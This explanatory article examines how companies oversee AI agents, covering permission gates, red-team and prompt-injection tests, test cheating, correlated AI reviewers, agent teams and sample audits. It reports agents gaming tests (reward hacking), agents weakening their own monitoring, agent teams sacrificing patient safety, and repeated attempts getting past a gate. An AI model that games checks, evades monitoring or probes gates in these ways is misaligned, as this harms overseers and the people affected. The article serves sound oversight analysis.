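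In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier can detect danger from the command itself, but only the user knows what they meant to allow.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the gate for two weeks and told Anthropic which attacks had worked. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised gate caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Apollo designed these attacks to defeat the gate, so 7% isn't the rate to expect in ordinary work.

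Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the gate, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the gate to prevent. The test is better evidence for OpenAI's automatic review, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the review switched on.

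The choice of model can matter more than the checkpoint. In December 2026, the safety startup Gray Swan published a comparison of models in which attackers had up to 15 tries. The attackers' success rates ranged from 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% against a freely downloadable Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The fallback after three blocks guards against repeated attempts. If an agent keeps trying for the same forbidden result and the gate misses each attempt with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. With unlimited attempts, one would eventually succeed. False alarms should rarely trigger the fallback. At a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would have a 1-in-16-million chance if they were independent, but they probably cluster when an agent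 tries several versions of a harmless command.

### Exact checkers

A gate determines whether an action is acceptable, but someone or something still has to check whether the work is correct. In mathematics, a program can check this exactly. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days, with occasional directions from one researcher. The proof is 13 million lines long, and a person reading a line every ten seconds for 40 hours a week would need more than 17 years to finish it.

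Nobody had to check each step of the proof, because the agents wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however convincing the agent's explanation.

The agents needed even less supervision two months later. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. They started with 47 smaller results from the earlier proof and a list of 60 statements to prove. Lean caught the mathematical errors but couldn't check what else the agents might do with their tools. Each agent therefore worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the actions afterwards.

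Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people meant to prove. If someone had stated Fermat's theorem only for exponents divisible by four by mistake, Lean would have accepted a proof of that, which mathematicians have had since the seventeenth century. For the September proof, a program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main shared library of Lean mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading an effort to formalise the theorem, also reviewed the result. People still had to make sure the statement was right, but they had to understand only one short statement and its definitions instead of 13 million lines.

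Few office tasks have a checker this good. When a customer requests a refund for a broken vase, a program can establish whether the order exists, whether its price covers the refund, and whether the claim arrived in time according to the courier's record, but not whether the vase was broken when the customer opened the box.

Partial checks are still useful. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated people whose agents had to place a group food order. A rule that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than rerunning them did, even though the rule didn't check whether the order was right.

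### Tests that agents can cheat

Most software has ordinary tests instead of proofs. A test tries some inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so a program can pass and still fail on inputs the test didn't try. The agent may also find a way to pass the test without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might copy from the answer key.

Gray Swan's tracker measures how often AI models cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases. The rate was 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

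These rates depend heavily on the test. In October the Center for AI Safety released CheatBench, on which Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time and the model with the next-lowest rate cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A company can't assume that either rate applies to its own pipeline. Automated counts of cheating may also be too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute treats its counts as lower bounds because the AI monitor that produces them misses some cases.

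Even moderate cheating makes a passed test much weaker evidence that the work is good. Suppose an agent does 60% of its tasks properly and cheats to pass the test on half of the rest. Then 80% of the work passes, and a quarter of that work is bad. A company that removes its reviewer because the tests pass would not see this problem in its test results.

Tests that the agents wrote themselves carry a further risk because they will miss whatever the agents consistently overlook. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis warns that agent-written code and tests build up over months and become the standard for judging later work.

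### Why independence matters

Adding a second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches nine-tenths of what gets past the first, and only 1% of errors get past both. If they fail on the same cases, 10% get past both and the second check is worthless. For two checks with the same miss rate m, the share of errors that both miss is

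m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the mistakes of nine AI models correlated when they judged the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between any two models was 0.39, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected by chance. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss about 4.5%. That is better than one check, but more than four times the 1% they would miss if their mistakes were independent.

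Extra judges soon add very little. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these nine models, that comes to 2.2. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling. A unanimous panel is therefore much weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

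The problem is worse when a model reviews its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images, and models then judged some of the wrong answers without being told which model wrote each one. They accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was.

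Using a different model as the reviewer helps, though perhaps less than hoped. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that pairs of reviews reported. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their combined distinct findings, and reviews by different models shared 37–46%. If each review reports 100 problems, a second review adds about 31 new ones if it is by the same model and 37 to 46 if it is by a different one. Some of these may be false alarms, and the study did not test whether the models' errors were correlated.

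### What AI reviewers miss

A reviewer also needs something to compare the work with. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short programs and asked AI models to find them. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. Zietsman then planted bugs that broke specialised rules, such as how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, and gave the programs to four AI reviewers, five times each.

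In the fuel program, Zietsman had swapped the reserve times for jets and piston aircraft. Claude approved the swapped values in all five reviews, while Google's Gemini caught the mistake every time, so changing the reviewer solved this problem. But all four reviewers missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 reviews. Automatic tests based on the written rules caught every bug.

Those tests had an unfair advantage because whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. Five planted bugs are also too few to establish a general catch rate. The medical coding rule is still a useful warning for the retailer. That rule was at least public, whereas no model has learned the retailer's unpublished rule that gifts have a longer refund period. An AI reviewer can apply the retailer's rule only if somebody supplies it in writing. In an earlier round, Zietsman accidentally left the rules in the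 programs' descriptions and found that the reviewer was comparing the code with them.

An AI reviewer sometimes finds a problem and approves the work anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. A company that records only the verdict would lose that information. It could instead have a program hold back any change for which the reviewer lists a defect, though this would cause more false alarms.

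AI reviewers can still be useful. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained as critics caught more bugs than unaided people did. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but did so less often when working with a person.

### When every agent leaves the check to another

A team of agents can miss a danger that one agent working alone would have caught. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers running on the same model. In one task they built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to 1,000 dollars per patient. No program could do both, so the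 agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars and discharging one cost 500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and treating 27 of those 28 would bring the average to 1,445 dollars even if nobody else were treated.

Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, leaving about 16 more patients out of 28 untreated. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and five points or less for the two other models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a good result on one task doesn't show that a team will be safe on another.

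Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Each programmer kept to its own part. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to try to fix it when they discovered that it harmed patients.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Neither did a group chat or telling every programmer agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety document with a safety lead, one agent assigned to make the whole system safe and allowed to change any file.

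Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases on average. The difference shrank to four points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the system, discovered harm and tried to fix it. The model that labelled these behaviours had to support each label with a quotation, but it had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. In the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, so the remedy may work differently with others.

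The finding suggests that adding checking agents to the refund pipeline isn't enough. If one agent checks the amount and another checks the letter, each may fail to compare the decision with the courier's record unless it is instructed to.

### Limits and rollback

Spending and rate limits work without anyone having to recognise a mistake. Suppose the retailer normally pays 60 refunds an hour and a program halts payments once they reach 100 in an hour. If a fault makes the agent pay all 125 claims that arrive in an hour, the limit stops it after 48 minutes. The retailer then loses at most 8,000 dollars, instead of 80,000 by closing time. A limit on trades per customer order could have halted Knight Capital's faulty system almost at once.

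A limit on payments won't detect an agent that wrongly refuses every claim, because the agent spends nothing and the retailer's accounts look unusually good. The retailer would need an alarm for too few refunds as well as too many. Errors that build up slowly also stay below any limit that leaves room for ordinary variation.

Companies also need to limit what the agents themselves cost. TechRadar's *Scaling smart* reports that one software team at Amazon unexpectedly ran up $1.8 million in AI charges on a project to match author data to book listings. Some developers now cap how many times agents can hand a task to one another, which stops them from passing it around indefinitely.

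Rollback makes it safer to allow an action without checking it first, which is why Anthropic's auto mode allows edits inside a project. But version control can restore only work that has been saved to it. Anthropic therefore added a step in which the classifier checks the state of the project before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

The retailer could make refunds reversible by holding each one for 24 hours before sending the money. Customers would wait a day, but the retailer wouldn't have to pay anyone to read every case. If somebody discovered a fault in that time, the retailer could cancel the payments instead of asking customers to return them.

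### Logs, audits and escalation

A log records what the agent did, so people can later work out what went wrong. It prevents nothing by itself, and most logs are too long for people to read. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis found that OpenAI had an AI model monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with results arriving around 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people read roughly 30 summaries a week. At either company, a warning could come after the company had put the code into use. Agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so the logs and the stop control should be kept where the agent can't change them.

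Monitors can also become outdated. When a company switches to a new model, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitor may keep using rules written for the old model.

Sample audits measure how well the rest of the system is working, provided the sample is large enough. If a clerk reads 100 randomly chosen refunds and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a sample that size would be clean about one time in 20 at that rate. At 3%, the retailer would make 210 wrong decisions in a week of 7,000 cases. In general, n clean cases rule out error rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean cases, or 15 hours of reading.

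An audit should also include cases the gate blocked, or nobody will discover the customers it wrongly turned away. Reading these cases comes closest to replacing what the clerk used to learn from doing the work. A program can count broken parcels by courier only after somebody suspects that the courier matters.

Escalation brings a person back for selected cases. At Garner Health, an American healthcare technology company, an agent pauses for a person only when it needs context it can't find, according to Vorwerck. That works when the agent detects that something is missing. In the misread-date case, the agent had a delivery date, so it had no reason to pause. A rule that sends a person every refusal within a few days of the deadline would have caught the case without depending on the agent's confidence.

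### What remains for people

A log can show that the agent misread the date, but someone still has to decide whether to pay the customer and change how the retailer handles dates. Working out what happened is also difficult when agents from several companies hand work to one another. Anita Srinivasan (2026) points out in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* that the company using such a system may not know which agents acted on its behalf. Identifying each developer's part in the harm requires records of the exchanges between agents, and she argues that policymakers should require companies to be able to trace those exchanges.

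People also still have to decide what a gate allows. A gate can apply a spending limit, but someone has to set it at 50 dollars instead of 500 and change it when prices or fraud patterns change. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis found that the public safety documents of leading AI developers name no person or team for several such powers, including the power to pause or restrict a model. The companies may have assigned these powers privately, but outsiders can't tell.

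Several executives interviewed in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* place responsibility with whoever designs the agent's authority. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, says of any important workflow, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The named person must be able to change or suspend the workflow. Without that power, they would be in much the same position as the clerk who approved 1,000 refunds a day.

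## Deciding which steps can run without approval

Whoever answers for a workflow has to decide, step by step, where it should still stop for a person. A review prevents a loss only when the agent has made an error and the reviewer catches it, so the review is worth keeping where

e × k × L > c + d

Here e is the error rate at that step, k the catch rate, L the loss from an uncaught error, c the cost of reviewing one case and d the cost of the delay. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents, using the error rate that remains after review instead of the catch rate. Under this rule, no single confidence threshold suits every field in a document, because a wrong total may cost far more than a wrong postcode.

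In the refund pipeline, e is 2% and c is 1.50 dollars. Ignoring delay, the rule gives these results:

| Loss per uncaught error | Catch rate above which a review pays |
| --- | --- |
| $80 | 94% |
| $200 | 38% |
| $500 | 15% |
| $2,000 | 4% |

Losses that average 80 dollars can vary widely. Suppose 20 of the day's 1,000 claims are for 2,000 dollars each and the other 980 average 41 dollars. Errors in each group then cost the retailer about 800 dollars a day. If reviewers catch 39% of errors, as the programmers in the coding experiment did, reading the 20 large claims costs 30 dollars and prevents about 312 dollars in losses, while reading the 980 small ones costs 1,470 dollars and prevents about the same amount. The retailer should require approval for the large refunds and issue the small ones without it, with a clerk auditing a sample.

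Reviewers also block some correct work, which adds to their cost. If a clerk wrongly blocks 1% of correct refunds and each mistake costs 10 dollars in complaints, that adds about 10 cents to the cost of each review. If each wrong refund loses 80 dollars, a clerk who caught every error would then only break even.

Lowering the error rate is sometimes cheaper than checking for errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared drafts written by a small AI model and reviewed by another model with drafts written by a stronger model working alone. Neither arrangement let an error through on the 20 sets of material, but the reviewed drafts cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long.

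Partial review can make sense even when all the actions are alike. In a model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if errors stay isolated, the cheapest policy is to review every action or none. But if errors spread through other unreviewed actions, each additional unreviewed action adds more risk than the last. In one example, the expected harm from an isolated action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so a real company would gain less from review.

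### Where the rule misleads

Applying the rule requires an error rate, which a company will underestimate if it counts only its reviewer's objections. If a clerk rightly rejects eight of 1,000 refunds but catches only 40% of the errors the retailer plants to test her, the agent is probably making about 20 errors per 1,000 refunds.

A wrong estimate of the error rate can also lead an AI reviewer to skip its checks. In another experiment from *Counting the Bandages*, researchers told the reviewing model how often drafts contained errors, that looking up a line took three minutes and that a missed error wasted ten hours. With those figures, checking every line saves time overall once the error rate exceeds 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either every line or none, and it switched from none to all near that rate. If a company tells such a reviewer that the error rate is 2% and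 the rate later rises to 10%, the reviewer may still check nothing.

Rare catastrophes are even harder to assess. Suppose an error could cost 10 million dollars. If its chance is 1 in 100,000 per action, the expected loss is 100 dollars, and a 1.50 dollar review is worthwhile even if it catches only 2% of these errors. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is one dollar, and the review costs more than it could save. A company can't tell from a few thousand clean runs which of these chances it faces. Expected loss also gives no extra weight to losses that would bankrupt the company. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for qualifying agents that lets a company set a separate limit on such losses, for example on the chance of a severe event or on the average loss in the worst cases.

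The rule also gives the wrong answer when someone else bears the loss. A wrongly refused refund costs the customer 80 dollars and saves the retailer 80, at least until she complains. If the retailer enters only its own losses, it will never pay anyone to review refusals. Michigan's unemployment agency collected repayments and penalties from people it had wrongly accused, so its errors brought in money until the courts and the public objected. L has to include the customer's loss, but a company has little reason to count it unless the law or its reputation forces it to.

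A review is worth more than the rule suggests when the same error repeats in every case. Suppose the clerk audits one in every 49 small refunds as it goes out, or 20 a day, at a total cost of 30 dollars. Counted case by case, the errors she catches are worth about six dollars a day. But if the courier changes its date format and every refund is wrong, and she has an independent 39% chance of noticing the error in each refund she audits, she will notice it after about an hour on average. If she can then halt the run, the pipeline will have paid out about 5,000 dollars in small refunds by mistake, instead of 40,000 by closing time.

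Some decisions should be left out of the cost calculation. If a fraud accusation costs little on average, a company could use that average to justify never hearing the accused. European and British law give people a right to human intervention in many significant automated decisions, whatever the review costs.

### How many clean cases are enough

The 3/n bound for sample audits follows from the chance of a clean record. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

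p ≈ 3/n

Any higher error rate would produce an error-free record less than one time in 20. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper aimed especially at surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because no patient has yet come to harm.

| Clean cases | Highest error rate not ruled out | Errors a day at that rate, in 1,000 cases |
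| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 259 |
| 59 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A single error among 300 cases raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record isn't enough to establish that.

Together, the bound and the cost rule determine how much evidence a step needs. If delay is ignored, a company can drop a review once it has ruled out error rates above c/(kL), which takes about 3kL/c cases without an error. With a catch rate of 39%, that is 32 cases for a 41-dollar refund and 1,560 for a 2,000-dollar refund. At 20 large claims a day, the retailer would need 78 days without an error, and an agent that is wrong 2% of the time has practically no chance of achieving that.

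These numbers are valid only if the cases are independent and future cases resemble them. Three hundred refunds from one courier on one day may all depend on the same date format, so they provide much less evidence than 300 refunds from different weeks. Chatrath and colleagues grouped related cases, such as those from one patient or customer, before calculating their bounds.

A record made under review also understates how often the agent makes mistakes, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) explains in its account of a gate for AI agents. If a clerk stops the agent's bad refunds, the record shows only how often the two fail together, but the company needs to know how often the agent will fail alone. It can find out by saving each of the agent's decisions before the clerk acts and having someone else check a sample.

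Even a low error rate per action can make a failure likely over a long run. At an error rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 unattended actions is 99.3%. A company that can't tolerate a single failure has to first consider how many actions it expects to run.

Changing the model voids the estimate because the clean cases came from the old one. The new model may do better on average but worse on gift returns. New kinds of input also void the estimate, even when the model stays the same. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical certificates for agents depend on assumptions about how well test results carry over to real use, and that audits do not test those assumptions.

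The calculation is even less reliable against an adversary, because the bound treats errors as chance events. A fraudster looks for the one kind of complaint that makes the agent pay and then sends it a hundred times. Clean results on 300 honest claims are almost no evidence that the agent would withstand this.

### Schemes that widen autonomy in stages

Several organisations propose removing approval gradually, as results come in. A guide by GitLab, a developer software company, sets out three stages in which the agent first suggests an action, then acts with approval, and finally runs by itself within limits while people handle exceptions. Before moving a step to the next stage, a company should choose the success rate and number of cases that would justify the change. Once the step meets that standard, the company should use regular reviews to ask why the step has not been given more autonomy.

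GitLab lets each company choose the number, and its signals mostly measure how often the agent succeeds rather than how much its failures cost. Shifting the burden of proof is sensible for renaming files or sorting support tickets. For 2,000-dollar refunds, it would pressure staff to remove a check that pays for itself at a catch rate of 4%.

The market research firm IDC (2026) rejects vendors' benchmarks as a basis for the decision and sets a stricter test. Its six conditions include enough real transactions to rule out chance, a complete audit trail, and no human correction of a serious error during the measurement period. But a reviewer who has stopped reading makes no corrections, so that last condition can be met even if the system makes serious errors.

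*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) acknowledges this problem and recommends monitoring reviewers and occasionally planting errors. Under its scheme, an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. To be promoted, the agent must have a correction rate that is low and lower than it was three measurement periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. As written, the rule never promotes an agent that has needed no corrections in any period, because its correction rate cannot fall. The paper's small pilot tested how to restore the quality of an agent's answers, not whether these promotions were safe.

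*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* proposes a required number of consecutive approvals for each type of action, such as 59 for ordinary shell commands. One rejection resets the count to zero. An agent that fails 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row. Because the scheme allows unlimited attempts, that agent would eventually qualify, and so would a worse one. The 95% confidence applies to a single series of 59 cases, not to the best series in a year. The actual product requires only ten clean approvals, which is too few to rule out a failure rate of one in four. But it permanently bars 13 types of action from running unattended, including deleting a repository and changing access rights.

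Chatrath and colleagues' method avoids the problem of repeated attempts. A company uses one set of cases to choose the cheapest oversight policy that meets its reliability target, freezes the policy, and tests it on unused cases. The policy qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability is above the target. If the policy fails, the company can't adjust it and retest it on the same cases.

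A test of this policy covered 16 agent systems and 750 questions about patients' records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. The policy selected cases by the agent's stated confidence, so Sonnet 5 probably needed less review because its confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A company that compared only the agents' accuracy would miss the extra staff cost of reviewing GPT-5.4's cases.

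### What large deployers do

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a staged system in use at Meta that can add a code change to the shared code without human review. The change must first pass fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, an AI reviewer and automatic tests.

Some of these changes come from an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are standing instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. A runbook can use RADAR only if its changes have caused no production incidents in 60 days, people have rarely rejected or reversed them, and there have been enough of them to judge. Most runbooks can use RADAR only for the 20% of changes with the lowest predicted risk, while those with a strong record can use it for the lowest 50%. Each runbook's daily limit can rise to 2,000 changes. Approved changes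 are held for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 by the time of the study. Engineers reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues do not present this as a causal effect, because RADAR selects low-risk changes. In an example they give, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then have about a thirteenth of the riskiest group's incident rate, whoever reviewed them. The results show that Meta can identify a large amount of safe work, but not that the same changes would have fared worse with human reviewers.

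Meta also had a practical reason to act, because the number of changes per developer had risen 51% in a year and the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for its own staff and, in August 2026, for individual and team plans. It remained opt-in for large organisations, which had more time to prepare. Anthropic based the decision on its own tests and combined usage data, not on each customer's record. That suits a general-purpose product, but a company that adopts the default still does not know the error rate for its own steps.

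### Approve what matters, or supervise the exceptions

Mitchell and colleagues make a strong case for keeping human approval of consequential actions. Companies buy agents so that nobody has to specify every step, but this also means nobody can list every way the agents might fail. Thorough tests of long tasks also cost more than most companies can afford. Someone who understands what is at stake therefore has to do some of the checking while the agent works.

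The argument is stronger for irreversible actions, because a record of successful runs doesn't make a deleted database easier to restore. An article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends stricter approval, simulation or a staged rollout when a company can't guarantee that it can reverse an action. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a register of consequential actions, each with its own checkpoint, approver and escalation path. It accepts that at scale some of these checkpoints can be programs with fixed rules instead of people.

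Critics reply that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in a plan she may not have followed. They also warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny.

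Supporters of supervision by exception argue that human attention is limited. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, argue that requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". They focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent effectively and step in. They also found that on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as the user interrupted it. Combined with the poor catch rates for permission prompts, this is a persuasive argument against requiring approval for every action.

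This argument is much weaker against requiring approval for a few important actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports an experiment in which an agent installed 53 add-ons and its gate held or blocked 170 actions, 145 of them ordinary shell commands. An operator who let those commands run unattended would face 25 interruptions, about one for every two add-ons, and could read each properly. The experiment used one model in an isolated environment, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

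Supervision by exception also fails when nothing flags the exception, as with the misread delivery date, or when the damage is done in nine seconds, before anyone can step in. Requiring approval fails when the list of consequential actions is incomplete, as with the PocketOS rule, which covered only destructive git commands. A company should therefore define consequential actions by their effects, such as deleting live data or paying more than 500 dollars, and block unfamiliar actions until somebody has classified them. The senior sign-off that Amazon reportedly required would have depended partly on the engineer's rank, which is a poor guide to how much damage a command can do.

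The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Anthropic makes an exception for high-stakes changes to live systems, and Mitchell and colleagues support automatic checks where no judgement is needed. For most pipelines, it is sensible to let reversible actions with minor consequences run without approval, with a person stepping in only when a problem arises, and to require approval for actions with serious or permanent consequences.

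### When to put the person back

A company should write down the conditions for restoring approval before it removes the reviewer, because afterwards restoring any check will look like a loss of speed. The simplest condition is a change in the system. The World Economic Forum recommends reauthorising an agent when its tools, scope or context change, when its behaviour drifts, or after an incident. The Infosecurity Magazine article also lists changes to the model and its instructions as conditions.

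Audit results provide another trigger, though a small sample detects only large changes. At 20 audits a day, the retailer checks 140 claims a week, which should contain about three errors at the usual 2% rate. If it restores approval whenever a careful auditor finds seven or more errors in a week, it will do so in about one week out of 40 even when the error rate hasn't changed. If the rate doubles, it will restore approval in only about one week out of three, and if the rate triples, in about three out of four. The retailer also needs triggers that do not depend on a weekly count, such as an unusual number of refusals, repeated blocks by the gate, or several near-identical claims from new accounts.

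A single serious incident should be enough to make a step require approval again, even if its average performance is good. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents from landing changes through RADAR. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, a skill automatically loses its autonomy when corrections exceed a limit or the inputs look unfamiliar, and only a person can restore it.

Restoring approval achieves little if the reviewer is overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long they spend on each request, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the pipeline, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

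The retailer's one remaining clerk can read 160 refunds a day. If a trigger restores approval for all 1,000, she will either fall 840 behind on the first day or start approving them unread. The plan has to specify which refunds she reads first, probably the largest, and whether the others wait or are issued unchecked.
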